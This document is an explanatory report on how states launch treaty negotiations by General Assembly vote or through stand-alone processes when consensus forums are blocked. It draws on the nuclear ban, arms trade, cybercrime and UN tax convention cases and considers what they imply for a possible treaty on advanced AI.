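# Starting international treaty negotiations without consensus or the major powers, and what this could mean for advanced AI

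## What does it take to start a treaty negotiation?

A multilateral treaty is a written agreement in which several states accept legal obligations towards one another. Such treaties cover chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, and some governments would like one for autonomous weapons or for advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their successors). Before anyone drafts a treaty, a group of states has to decide to negotiate it. Many of the standing bodies where states could make that decision work by consensus, so a single government can keep talks from starting for decades.

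The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva is the usual example. It exists to negotiate arms control treaties, its 65 members include all the known nuclear-armed states, and its rules require consensus for every decision. For a long time this worked. The Conference and its predecessors drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996. It has produced no treaty since. For most of those years the members could not agree on a programme of work, because they ranked the subjects differently and some would let one subject go forward only if another did too. In 2009 they agreed on a programme that included talks on banning the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. Pakistan then objected to the steps needed to carry out the programme, and the talks never began. In 2025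 the members re-established five subsidiary bodies and agreed on a schedule for their meetings.

### Consensus, unanimity and voting

Diplomats use the word "consensus" more narrowly than other people do. A 2005 UN legal opinion defines it as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". The opinion is quoted in *An Agenda for Action* (2022), a report by Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons and wants states to negotiate it in a forum that can decide by vote. Under the UN definition, nobody counts supporters. The chair announces that the meeting seems ready to adopt a proposal, and the meeting adopts it unless a delegation objects.

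The UN's lawyers have been wary of going much further. UNCITRAL (2007), a secretariat note on the procedures of the UN Commission on International Trade Law, collects opinions in which they repeatedly say that consensus has no authoritative definition. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo, 2026), by a UN disarmament official, likewise works from historical cases and offers no legal definition. Practice has been more consistent. A delegation may dislike a text, put its reservations on the record and still let the text pass. France did this in 1987, when the trade law Commission sent the General Assembly a draft convention on international bills of exchange. The French delegate did not oppose consensus, but asked for the report to include his government's view that the draft had shortcomings which would discourage states from joining.

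Unanimity means that every state votes in favour, though UN usage sometimes also applies the word to a vote with abstentions and nobody against. Delegates also confuse unanimity with consensus. In 1973 the Commission's report recorded a decision on arbitration as unanimous, and African members protested that there had not even been consensus on one of its paragraphs, since they had entered reservations to it. By the lawyers' definition, they were right that the decision was not unanimous but wrong that the paragraph lacked consensus, because a reservation is not an objection. Majority voting differs from both because a proposal can pass despite formal objections.

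An objection does more damage in a body whose rules require consensus than in one that uses consensus by habit. Most UN bodies use it by habit. Any member can still demand a vote, which the body must then hold even if the majority would rather not, and the objector may well lose. The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) agreed in 1968 to seek consensus and to vote when it couldn't reach one. By 2007 it had held one formal vote, in 1978, in a dispute over moving its secretariat to Vienna. In a forum that can decide only by consensus, such as the Conference on Disarmament, an objection is enough to block a proposal. UNCITRAL reports the view that consensus works best as the preferred method rather than the only one, because requiring it lets any participant "hold the others to ransom".

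### From agenda to entry into force

A treaty passes through nine stages, and the power of a single state changes along the way.

| Stage | What states do | Can one state stop the others in a consensus forum? | Can it where states vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Put the subject on the list for a meeting | Yes | No |
| Discussion | Exchange views, often in a group of experts | Yes | No |
| Mandate | Tell a body what to negotiate, by when and under which rules | Yes | No |
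| Rules of procedure | Settle how the negotiators will take decisions | Yes | No |
| Negotiation | Draft and amend the text | Yes | No |
| Adoption | Fix the final text | Yes | No |
| Signature | Each state signs, or does not | No | No |
| Ratification | Each state consents to be bound, or does not | No | No |
| Entry into force | The treaty starts to bind the states that ratified it | Only if the treaty makes that state's ratification a condition | Only if the treaty makes that state's ratification a condition |

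When a body decides by consensus, a single state can hold up a meeting by refusing to adopt the agenda. Russia did this in March 2022, when an expert group on autonomous weapons met for five days under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties whose meetings decide by consensus. Russia said that sanctions prevented its representatives from travelling to Geneva. According to Human Rights Watch, the group lost two days to the dispute and spent the other three in closed, informal sessions without procedural standing. In the UN General Assembly, the same objection would have led at most to a vote, because the Assembly's rules let a majority place an item on its agenda.

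Subjects tend to get stuck at the discussion stage, because a body can talk about a weapon for years without a mandate to negotiate. The verbs in a mandate show whether it calls for discussion or negotiation. In December 2021 most CCW parties wanted to move towards binding rules on autonomous weapons, but Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those who opposed a binding protocol. The meeting settled for telling its experts to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Under that wording, delegates can spend every session on proposals, in good faith, without ever having to produce a draft treaty. By contrast, the General Assembly's December 2016 resolution on nuclear weapons convened a conference "to negotiate a legally binding instrument".

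The rules of procedure get less attention than the mandate but may matter as much. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the default rules. Under Article 9(1), a text needs the consent of all the states that took part in drawing it up. Article 9(2) makes an exception for international conferences, which adopt a text by a vote of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless a two-thirds majority chooses a different rule. On the usual UN reading, abstentions do not count as votes. If 150 states attend and 30 abstain, 120 votes count, so 80 votes in favour are enough to adopt the text. Defeating it takes 41 opponents, compared with one under a consensus rule.

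The exception also lets two-thirds of a conference decide to proceed by consensus, and the states that write a mandate can require consensus in advance. If they do, a majority can open the negotiation, but any participant can prevent its conclusion. The decision rule in a resolution that launches treaty talks is therefore worth checking, along with the subject and the deadline.

Negotiators vote on treaty texts less often than the rules would suggest. The conferences that produced the bans on landmines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) and nuclear weapons (2017) all had a two-thirds rule for matters of substance. The landmine negotiators never used the rule, and the cluster munitions conference adopted its text by acclamation. Only the nuclear weapons conference needed a vote to adopt its text, with one state against and one abstaining. Under consensus, the one vote against would have been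 enough to block the treaty. Human Rights Watch credit the voting rule with stronger texts in all three cases. This is plausible, since delegates who know they can be outvoted have a reason to compromise. But in the landmine and cluster munitions talks, states had to endorse a declaration in favour of a treaty before they could take full part in the final negotiations. Governments already committed to the goal would probably have reached agreement under most rules, so we cannot tell from these cases how much the voting rule contributed.

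A drafting body that cannot agree and does not want to vote can leave the disagreement for a later meeting to resolve. The trade law Commission did this in 1972 with a draft convention on time limits for claims in international sales. It put the disputed provisions in square brackets, the usual mark for text not yet agreed, and left them for a diplomatic conference.

After a treaty is adopted, each state decides for itself whether to join. Signing usually signals an intention to ratify. Ratification, or accession for a state that did not sign, makes the treaty binding on that state. A hostile government can decline to sign or ratify, but this does not stop other states from going ahead unless the drafters made its ratification a condition of the treaty's entry into force. If the drafters require only a certain number of ratifications, no particular state is indispensable. The landmine treaty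 did this and entered into force within eighteen months of its adoption. If the drafters name the states that must ratify, any one of those states can hold up the whole treaty. This has happened to the 1996 test-ban treaty, which requires ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force.

### A majority can write a treaty but cannot make a state join it

Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that is not a party to it without that state's consent. A conference can adopt a text by whatever majority its rules require, but each government decides for itself whether to be bound. However large the majority, a state that voted against the text, abstained or did not attend has no obligations under it unless it consents. The landmine treaty had 33 non-parties in 2022, including China, Russia and the United States. A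 rule can also come to bind non-parties, more slowly, through customary international law, which forms when states in general follow a practice because they believe that the law requires it. Even then, a state that objected consistently while the custom was forming can usually claim an exemption.

Adopting a treaty text by consensus does not mean that states will consent to be bound by it, although defenders of consensus sometimes argue as if it did. In 1987, France chose not to block a text but said in the same statement that it doubted states would join. UN legal opinions in UNCITRAL also state explicitly that a decision has the same legal status whether a body reached it by consensus or by vote.

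The case for consensus has to be political, and it is a respectable one. Its supporters expect governments to be more likely to ratify a text that they helped to shape and could have blocked. When the trade law Commission chose its working method, supporters of consensus pointed out that a uniform law approved by only a small majority would not be very uniform. Ebo describes the problem for disarmament as balancing progress against the legitimacy that states attach to consensus outcomes. That balance differs between a forum that has produced texts slowly and one that has produced none for thirty years.

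### Ways round a consensus forum, and when they help

States have found three ways to start a treaty negotiation when a forum that requires consensus cannot agree to one. First, they can launch it through a UN General Assembly resolution, adopted by majority vote. Second, a group of willing states can convene a stand-alone process outside any existing body, as Norway did for cluster munitions after the 2006 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on treaty talks. Third, states can use an existing treaty if its clauses allow a majority of its parties to adopt an amendment or a protocol.

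What any of these can achieve depends on who objects. People who complain that consensus has blocked a treaty often conflate two different situations.

A lone objector may be holding up a text that the major powers want. In 1996 India kept the Conference on Disarmament from adopting the test-ban treaty, which the five recognised nuclear powers were ready to sign, and the treaty's supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote. Changing the forum solves most of the problem in a case like this, because the states whose conduct matters most intend to join anyway. (Most, but not all: India is one of the 44 states on the treaty's list.)

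A majority may also proceed over the objections of the major powers, as it did with the nuclear weapons ban of 2017. The nuclear-armed states declined to take part in those negotiations. The majority adopted the treaty by vote, but it does not bind the governments that have the weapons. Whether such a treaty is still worth having depends on how it affects the behaviour of states outside it over time, which procedural rules cannot determine.

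The talks on autonomous weapons have faced both problems. Russia alone held up the agenda in 2022, and a body that votes could have quickly overruled it. In 2021, several military powers resisted a binding protocol, and a vote would not have made any of them join it.

The United States and China matter most for advanced AI. If both wanted a treaty and another government blocked consensus, supporters could put it to a vote instead, as they did with the test-ban treaty. If the United States or China objects, a majority of states can still negotiate and adopt a text, but the objector will have no legal duty to apply it to the AI companies under its jurisdiction.

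## How can a General Assembly vote start treaty talks?

Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. Governments that cannot start negotiations in a forum that requires consensus can instead propose a resolution in the Assembly and win a mandate by majority vote. The UN secretariat then organises the talks, and all members share the cost, including those that voted against the resolution.

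The Assembly has little power over its members, though. Under the United Nations Charter, it can discuss almost any international question, make recommendations and create whatever subsidiary bodies it needs. A mandate commits the UN's staff, meeting rooms and money to a conference, but the Assembly can only invite member states to attend.

### From draft resolution to conference

The mandate for the nuclear weapons ban went through the UN General Assembly's usual steps in about two months in 2016. *Statement from Executive Director Daryl G. Kimball*, from the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, lists six sponsoring governments: Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa. The sponsors submitted their draft to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security. Every member state has a seat on this committee and on the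 other five main committees. Under the Assembly's *Rules of Procedure*, the plenary (the full Assembly in formal session) normally waits for a committee's report before making a final decision.

On 27 October the First Committee approved the draft by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. A committee only recommends a resolution, and the plenary had yet to vote, so the Arms Control Association's headline, *UN Approves Start of Nuclear Ban Talks*, was slightly premature.

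Under Rule 153, a committee cannot recommend a resolution that costs money until the Secretary-General has estimated the expense (UN General Assembly, *Administrative and Budgetary Committee (Fifth Committee)*). The plenary then cannot vote until the Fifth Committee, which handles the budget, has had a chance to comment. The United Nations' *Taking forward multilateral nuclear disarmament negotiations* (2016) estimated that the nuclear ban talks would cost $692,600, with $252,000 for interpretation at 42 meetings over 21 days and the rest for documents in six languages. The secretariat could not identify anything to cut from the existing budget, so it asked for new money.

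According to a United Nations press summary, the plenary postponed its vote on the draft because of these budget implications. According to the official record, the UN General Assembly's *68th plenary meeting* (2016), the presiding officer suspended the meeting at 4.10 p.m. on Friday 23 December because the Fifth Committee had not finished its work. Delegates returned at 8.15 p.m. and adopted the mandate by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions.

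Rule 153 lets the Fifth Committee comment on a mandate but not veto it. The budget, however, needs a two-thirds majority, so opponents could in principle withhold the money with just over a third of the votes. In practice, a United Nations draft report on the revised budget listed the conference alongside the costs of Human Rights Council decisions and of work on a fissile material treaty. To cut off the funds, opponents would have had to win a vote on that line or oppose the wider budget. Delegations proposed three amendments to a related budget resolution that session, and the committee rejected all three.

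In 2016, the First Committee voted 123–38–16, but the mandate came from the later plenary vote of 113–35–13. Sixteen fewer states took part in the plenary vote, probably in part because of the hour and the date. Albania, Estonia and Italy later told the secretariat that they had meant to vote against, and the Comoros that it had meant to abstain. The secretariat notes such statements in the record but does not change the result.

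Once the plenary has adopted a mandate, the negotiating body can meet. For a treaty on nuclear weapons, the Assembly convened a conference with dates already fixed. In 2019, it created a committee of experts for a treaty on cybercrime, and the committee had to hold an organisational session first.

### How many votes does a mandate need?

Under Article 18 of the Charter, a resolution on an "important question" needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and any other resolution needs a simple majority. The Article's list of important questions includes recommendations on maintaining international peace and security, elections to the UN's main councils, the admission and expulsion of members, and the budget. As at treaty conferences, abstentions do not count as votes, so abstaining has the same effect on the result as being absent.

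| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Votes that count | Needed for a simple majority | Needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear ban, First Committee, October 2016 | 123 | 38 | 16 | 161 | 81 | 108 |
| Nuclear ban, plenary, December 2016 | 113 | 35 | 13 | 148 | 75 | 99 |
| Cybercrime, plenary, December 2019 | 79 | 60 | 33 | 139 | 70 | 93 |

The nuclear ban mandate cleared two-thirds in the plenary with 14 votes to spare. If the four delegations that voted by mistake had voted as they intended, the result would have been 109 to 38 with 14 abstentions. Two-thirds of those 147 votes is 98, so the mandate would still have passed with 11 votes to spare.

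The vote on the cybercrime mandate was much closer. Russia drafted the mandate, and the Assembly approved it over the objections of the European Union and the United States, as Gulf Today's *UN gives green light to draft treat to combat cybercrime* (2019) reported. The UN General Assembly's *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2019) lists China and India among the states in favour, and Japan and the United Kingdom among those against. The 79 votes in favour were a simple majority of the yes and no votes, but 14 short of two-thirds. If abstentions had counted, the sponsors would have needed 87 votes from the 172 states that took part, although some of the 33 abstainers might then have voted differently.

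Article 18 leaves room for argument about whether a treaty mandate counts as an important question, which requires a two-thirds majority. In the nuclear resolution, the Assembly invoked Article 11 of the Charter, which treats disarmament as part of maintaining international peace and security. An opponent could have used that to demand two-thirds, and the sponsors could have replied that the Assembly was convening a conference, not making a recommendation. They did not need to, because the 113 votes in favor were more than two-thirds. A mandate on crime is further from the wording of Article 18, and the Assembly required only a simple majority in the 2019 vote. Sponsors of an AI treaty might face a stricter voting requirement if they presented it as a matter of international security rather than science or trade.

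Opponents have a weaker argument if they appeal to the budget. Almost any mandate costs something, but according to a decades-old United Nations legal opinion, the cost of a decision does not by itself make it a budgetary question. Consistent with this, the cybercrime resolution asked the Secretary-General to allocate resources for the talks and passed with 57 per cent of the votes for and against. However, the United Nations' *Article 18*, a study of how the Assembly has applied the provision, has a heading for cases in which the Assembly used the two-thirds rule without any reference to the importance of the question.

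Opponents can also try to raise the threshold. Under Article 18(3), the Assembly can add new categories of important question by a simple majority. In 2019, the 60 opponents of the cybercrime resolution would have needed 20 of the 33 abstainers to outvote its supporters on such a motion. Those 80 votes would also have defeated the resolution itself, but a government that does not want to be seen voting against a cybercrime treaty may be willing to vote for a stricter procedure.

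The two-thirds threshold also affects the wording of a mandate. Any delegation may ask for a separate vote on part of a resolution, and if others object, the Assembly votes on whether to allow it. On an important question, each part put to a separate vote needs two-thirds to stay in the text. A minority of just over a third could therefore remove a deadline or a voting rule and leave the rest of the mandate intact. The requirement also protects the sponsors, because hostile amendments need two-thirds too. Once the Assembly has adopted a resolution, it can reopen the matter in the same session only by a two-thirds vote.

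Sponsors have reason to seek a two-thirds majority even when a simple majority would be enough, because a treaty conference normally needs two-thirds to adopt its text. A coalition that wins its mandate by 79 votes to 60 can start negotiations, but to adopt a treaty under that rule it will need to win over more states or persuade some opponents to abstain.

### What a mandate has to settle

A mandate should settle what the treaty is about, whether it will be legally binding, when the talks should end, how the negotiators will make decisions and who may attend. If the Assembly leaves one of these open, the negotiators or a later session of the Assembly will have to settle it, which gives opponents another chance to influence the answer. The 2016 and 2019 mandates differ considerably in how much they settled.

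| | Nuclear ban, 2016 | Cybercrime, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Prohibit nuclear weapons, "leading towards their total elimination" | Counter the criminal use of information and communications technologies |
| Legal nature | Legally binding instrument | Comprehensive international convention |
| Deadline | Fixed sessions in March and June–July 2017, then a progress report to the Assembly | None |
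| Decision rule | The Assembly's own rules, unless the conference agreed otherwise | Left open |
| Who may attend | All member states, with international organisations and civil society taking part | A committee open to all member states; no terms for other participants |

The conference's task under the nuclear mandate was only to write a prohibition, which states without nuclear weapons could do by themselves. They could hardly have worked out a detailed plan for dismantling warheads without the states that owned them. In the preamble to its resolution *Taking forward multilateral nuclear disarmament negotiations* (2016), the UN General Assembly accepted that verified destruction of the weapons would need further practical and legal measures.

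Because the sponsors asked for a "legally binding instrument", delegates at the 2017 conference also could not propose voluntary measures instead without departing from the mandate. Governments that do not want a treaty often propose such measures. In the talks on autonomous weapons, for example, several military powers have argued for manuals or codes of best practice, according to Human Rights Watch.

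The deadline was less strict. The Assembly called on participants to use their "best endeavours" to finish as soon as possible, and planned to review progress at its next session and decide what to do then. If the conference had failed in July, the mandate would not have prevented another round. The short calendar probably put more pressure on delegates than the wording did. Human Rights Watch wants any negotiation on autonomous weapons to have a "clear and ambitious" deadline, and partly blames the lack of one for the slow pace of the CCW talks.

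The nuclear conference started under the General Assembly's rules, which allow votes, and could change them only if it agreed to. This default mattered because supporters of a consensus rule would have had to persuade the other participants to adopt one. Under a mandate that prescribes consensus, supporters of voting have to secure the change instead.

Under the UN General Assembly's 2019 resolution on cybercrime, the new committee was to meet for three days in August 2020, agree on an outline and working arrangements, and send them to the Assembly for approval. This led to a second contested decision in May 2021, when the plenary adopted the UN General Assembly's resolution of the same title (2021) without first sending it through a main committee. According to a United Nations press summary, the resolution called for at least six sessions of ten days each, starting in January 2022, and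 a draft convention for the Assembly's session in 2023. The United Kingdom, which had voted against the original mandate, proposed an amendment to the section on outside participants and won a recorded vote on it. About two years passed between the first cybercrime mandate and the planned start of the negotiating sessions, compared with three months for nuclear weapons.

### How the nuclear ban treaty came about

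The campaign for what became the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons started outside the UN's disarmament bodies. In 2013 and 2014, Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna on what nuclear explosions do to people and whether anyone could help the victims. The participants had no mandate to negotiate and did not try to. But the subject suited governments without nuclear weapons, because any government could speak about burns, radiation and overwhelmed hospitals, while the nuclear-armed states could claim to know best about deterrence.

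At the end of the Vienna conference, Austria issued what became known as the Humanitarian Pledge, a promise to work towards closing a legal gap. Treaties banned biological and chemical weapons outright, but no global treaty banned nuclear weapons. More than a hundred states later endorsed the Pledge. It was a political statement and not legally binding, but the endorsements showed the core group, the few governments steering the effort, how much support a treaty might have.

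Supporters were working through the Assembly at the same time. Each December from 2012 to 2015, it passed a resolution on taking nuclear disarmament negotiations forward. The first set up an "open-ended" working group, meaning one open to all UN members, to develop proposals. The last set up another, which met in Geneva in 2016 without the nuclear-armed states. *Disarmament, non-proliferation and arms control*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes this second group as a notable success of that year's nuclear diplomacy. The group voted on its report, which recommended a conference in 2017 to negotiate a prohibition on nuclear weapons.

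That autumn the First Committee considered two related drafts, both listed in a United Nations press summary. States could support the first, on the Humanitarian Pledge, without committing to a date or a conference. The second would start negotiations. The Arms Control Association reported that France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States lobbied hard against the second draft and announced that they would not take part in the talks. In the plenary vote, those four and Israel voted against it, China, India and Pakistan abstained, and North Korea did not vote. Most of the other votes against came from US allies.

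The sponsors had their mandate, but they did not know who would attend. That December, *Controversial Nuclear Ban Talks to Begin* (Reif, 2016) listed other uncertainties too, including how long the talks would last and what the treaty would contain.

The conference met from 27 to 31 March 2017 and again from 15 June to 7 July. Elayne Whyte Gómez, a Costa Rican diplomat, presided. She heard general views in March and circulated a first draft in May, and delegates revised it in the second session. On 7 July they adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. A two-thirds majority of the 123 votes for or against would have been 82. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to attend, voted against. Singapore abstained, although it had voted for the mandate.

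The majority had gone from mandate to finished text in under seven months. But none of the nine nuclear-armed states took part, and almost all the participants already wanted a ban. The timetable is evidence that a like-minded majority can draft quickly once it has a mandate, but it is little evidence of how long a negotiation with the nuclear-armed states would have taken.

### Why sponsors often ask for a discussion first

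A government can vote for a working group without committing itself to a treaty, so votes to start discussions are usually easier to win than votes to start negotiations. On 23 December 2016, straight after adopting the nuclear ban mandate, the Assembly voted by 158 to 2, with 9 abstentions, for expert preparatory work on a fissile material treaty. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had opposed the ban conference but voted for this work. The comparison is imperfect, since they also liked the subject of the fissile material treaty better.

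A working group can show sponsors which wording loses votes and which governments are likely to boycott a negotiation. It also gives undecided governments time to form a view. The group may also produce a report that recommends a mandate. The nuclear sponsors had such a report, and the Assembly welcomed it in the same resolution that convened the conference. This made it harder for opponents to complain that the majority was rushing ahead unprepared.

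The main drawback is the time it takes. The sponsors of the nuclear ban took four years to get from the first working group resolution to a negotiating mandate. Opponents can also use a discussion to delay a decision, by arguing that states should wait until it ends. This tactic works best in a group that decides by consensus. The 2016 nuclear group could vote, and it reported within the year.

The UN's expert group on cybercrime moved far more slowly. It met five times between January 2011 and March 2019, with no meetings between February 2013 and April 2017, and its task was still to examine options for new legal responses. Russia and its supporters asked for a treaty in December 2019, before the group had finished, and won their mandate with far less support than the nuclear sponsors had received. A completed report recommending negotiations might have helped them, but the EU and the United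 States were objecting to a Russian proposal on a subject where they had strong interests. Two cases are too few to separate the effects of preparation and politics.

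## What happens when opponents take part, stay away or push back?

A government that loses the vote on a treaty mandate can attend the talks and try to change the text, stay away, or put pressure on the governments that remain. The nuclear-armed states stayed away from the 2017 talks on banning nuclear weapons, and the majority finished the treaty without them. Opponents of treaties on the arms trade, cybercrime and tax mostly attended. In 2025 the United States pressured other governments when the UN's shipping agency was about to vote on charging ships for their emissions.

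### Negotiating by consensus with a vote in reserve

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 sets common rules for exports of conventional weapons, from rifles to warships. Parties must refuse a transfer if they know the buyer would use the weapons for genocide or certain war crimes, and must assess other risks before approving any transfer.

The idea reached the General Assembly in 2006. In October the First Committee approved a resolution on it by 139 votes to 1, with 24 abstentions, according to a United Nations press summary. The United Nations reported a plenary vote of 153 to 1 in December, again with 24 abstentions. Both times, the United States cast the only vote against. The resolution did not open negotiations, although people often call it the treaty's mandate. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and it set up a group of experts to study, starting in 2008,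 whether a treaty was feasible and what it might cover.

The United States' single vote against 153 could not stop the process, but the sponsors wanted the world's largest arms exporter in the treaty. In October 2009 the Obama administration offered to support negotiations if the conference took its decisions by consensus. The sponsors agreed, although this would let any participant block the treaty. That December the Assembly voted to hold a four-week conference in 2012 on those terms, and the United States voted in favour.

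The United States was among the first to benefit. On the last day of the conference, in July 2012, its delegation said it needed more time. Russia and several other countries said the same, and the conference ended without a treaty.

The Assembly then called a final conference for March 2013. It kept the consensus rule, but it also kept the subject on its agenda and asked the conference's president to report back as soon as the meeting ended. On 28 March Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the final text. Mexico suggested that the conference could adopt the treaty anyway, because the UN had no agreed definition of consensus. Russia protested, and the president accepted that three formal objections were enough to block adoption. Five days later the sponsors put the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The three objectors voted against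 it, and China, India and Russia were among the abstainers.

The consensus rule had made the sponsors bargain with the exporters they hoped to include. The United States resisted full coverage of ammunition, so the drafters put ammunition in a separate article with lighter duties. They also kept a test the United States favoured, which requires a party to refuse an export on human rights grounds only if it finds an "overriding" risk. The Assembly vote then bypassed three governments that few sponsors had expected to join.

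Other sponsors could copy this design, but it protects a treaty only against objectors that the majority doesn't need as members. If the United States had objected in March 2013, the sponsors would probably still have had the votes to adopt the text, but it would have been full of concessions to a government that had rejected it.

The concessions did not get the United States to join either. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it in September 2013, but the Senate never approved it, and in 2019 the Trump administration told the UN that it would not ratify. China, which had abstained, joined in 2020. More than 110 states are now parties.

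### Opponents who stayed: the cybercrime convention

The Western governments that lost the 2019 vote on Russia's cybercrime mandate had little need for a new treaty, because many already belonged to the Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty on the same subject. CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026) reports that the convention gained its 82nd party in May 2026. These governments could have boycotted the talks but decided to attend.

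The voting rule gave opponents a good reason to take part. In 2021 the Assembly told the committee's delegates to seek consensus on matters of substance, but allowed them to decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting if the chair reported that every effort to reach consensus had been exhausted. The 79 states behind the mandate were short of two-thirds, so the 60 opponents could block a text by attending and voting against it. If they had stayed away, the same 79 votes would have carried the text unopposed.

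The text changed a good deal during the negotiations. Russia's 2021 draft listed 23 kinds of offence, including offences related to extremism and incitement to subversion. The final convention has eleven, among them breaking into computer systems, online fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material. Western delegations also won an article on human rights, which rules out reading the convention as permission to suppress basic freedoms. In the last session, in August 2024, Iran called for votes on deleting some of the safeguards and lost by wide margins.

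Russia and its supporters also gained a UN treaty on cybercrime, and its rules on sharing electronic evidence reach well beyond the eleven offences. The treaty's full title, as given in the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, reflects the compromise. It refers to cooperation against "certain crimes" committed with computers and to the sharing of electronic evidence of "serious crimes" in general. Human rights groups and technology companies thought the safeguards were too weak for such broad powers.

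The committee approved the text without a vote, and the Assembly adopted it the same way on 24 December 2024. Governments that had opposed the mandate let the treaty pass, partly because they had narrowed it and probably also because they wanted a say in what came next. Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* explains that the committee still had to write the rules of procedure for future meetings of the parties.

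The convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. An early UN report, reproduced in Global Issues' *Sixty-five nations sign first UN treaty to fight cybercrime* (2025), counted 65 signatories. Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime* gives the later figure of 72. Another table in the Dutch Treaty Database shows that Australia, Austria and Belgium signed on the first day. Albania, India, Kuwait, Norway and San Marino signed in September 2026, bringing the total to at least 77.

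The United States did not sign, though Global Initiative, a research network on organised crime, noted that it had not ruled out signing later. American diplomats had spent years on the text, but taking part did not commit the country to joining, just as it had not with the arms treaty.

The convention also needs forty ratifications, not just signatures, and enters into force 90 days after the fortieth, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Global Initiative expected states to reach that number fairly quickly. Azerbaijan ratified in April 2026. In February, Qatar had declared that it does not consider itself bound by Articles 14 to 16, which cover child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Forty ratifications with declarations like this would bring the convention into force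 but leave its parties with uneven obligations.

### One walkout, and many critics still in the room: the tax convention

African governments have long objected that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, writes the world's tax rules. In December 2022 Nigeria, on behalf of the African Group, won a General Assembly resolution to begin tax discussions at the UN. The Assembly then set up a committee to draft terms of reference for a convention, and later a second one to negotiate it. The sponsors won a vote at each step.

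| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly's Second Committee, November 2023: start drafting terms of reference | 125 | 48 | 9 |
| Drafting committee, August 2024: approve the terms | 110 | 8 | 44 |
| Second Committee, November 2024: start negotiations | 125 | 9 | 46 |
| Plenary, 24 December 2024: keep paragraph 2 of the resolution | 112 | 49 | 6 |
| Plenary, same day: keep paragraph 5 | 112 | 48 | 6 |
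| Plenary, same day: the whole resolution | 119 | 9 | 43 |
| Negotiating committee, February 2025: require consensus | 42 | 98 | 10 |

Votes on single paragraphs, reported by the accounting firm EY (2025), suggest that opposition shrank less between 2023 and 2024 than the fall from 48 votes against to 8 implies. On Christmas Eve 2024, 49 governments voted to delete paragraph 2, but minutes later only nine voted against the resolution as a whole. About forty governments, many of them European, evidently still disliked the plan but expected it to go ahead, so they preferred to abstain and keep some goodwill for the talks. The trade site Regfollower lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

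The negotiating committee first met in New York from 3 to 6 February 2025, two weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. On the first afternoon, the American delegate said that the convention's goals were inconsistent with US priorities and that the United States would take no further part in the talks and would oppose the outcome. His delegation then walked out. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–6 February 2025* (2025) describes the walkout and three more days of argument among the governments that stayed.

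Delegates argued mainly about how to take decisions. The European Union, Japan, Switzerland and others wanted consensus. Singapore warned that few countries would adopt tax rules that a simple majority had chosen. The African Group answered that consensus was always the aim, but the committee had a deadline and needed a way out of deadlock. As a compromise, Norway and Mexico proposed a two-thirds vote once the chair had found that consensus could not be reached. Others suggested a three-fifths vote, or different thresholds for the convention and its protocols, the more detailed agreements that would accompany it.

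On the last day, France proposed an amendment to require consensus, speaking also for Czechia, Italy, Malta and the United Kingdom. Ghana called for a vote, and the amendment lost 42 to 98. The chair's proposal then passed without objection. EY reports that under this proposal a simple majority will generally be enough, and only the substance of a protocol needs two-thirds. Tove Maria Ryding of Eurodad, a network of campaign groups, attended the session and gave the same account in Agence Europe's *United Nations makes progress on development of universal cooperation convention*. Canada's complaint that afternoon about a simple majority also fits this account. The bulletin's introduction says that the proposal set a two-thirds threshold for all matters of substance, but that is probably a slip.

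The supporters of consensus lost because they needed to win a vote to adopt it as the rule. The sponsors of the arms trade conference had accepted consensus in advance to bring in the United States. In the tax talks, the United States had already left, so the majority had much less reason to accept consensus.

According to Eurodad's *An important step forward for UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2025), the United States urged other governments to leave, and none did. A year later, Eurodad's *Momentum builds in UN Tax Convention negotiations* reported that every UN member except the United States was still taking part. Ryding argued that the American absence could lead to a more ambitious treaty, but in the same statement complained that European governments seemed mainly interested in removing the substance from the text. National Herald's *Fossil fuel firms may face global climate tax under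 proposed UN framework* reports that negotiators had softened a link between fossil fuel profits and compensation for climate damage, and had dropped a plan for a global register of assets. Both changes came after the walkout, so the text grew weaker even without the United States, while other rich countries with similar objections were still taking part.

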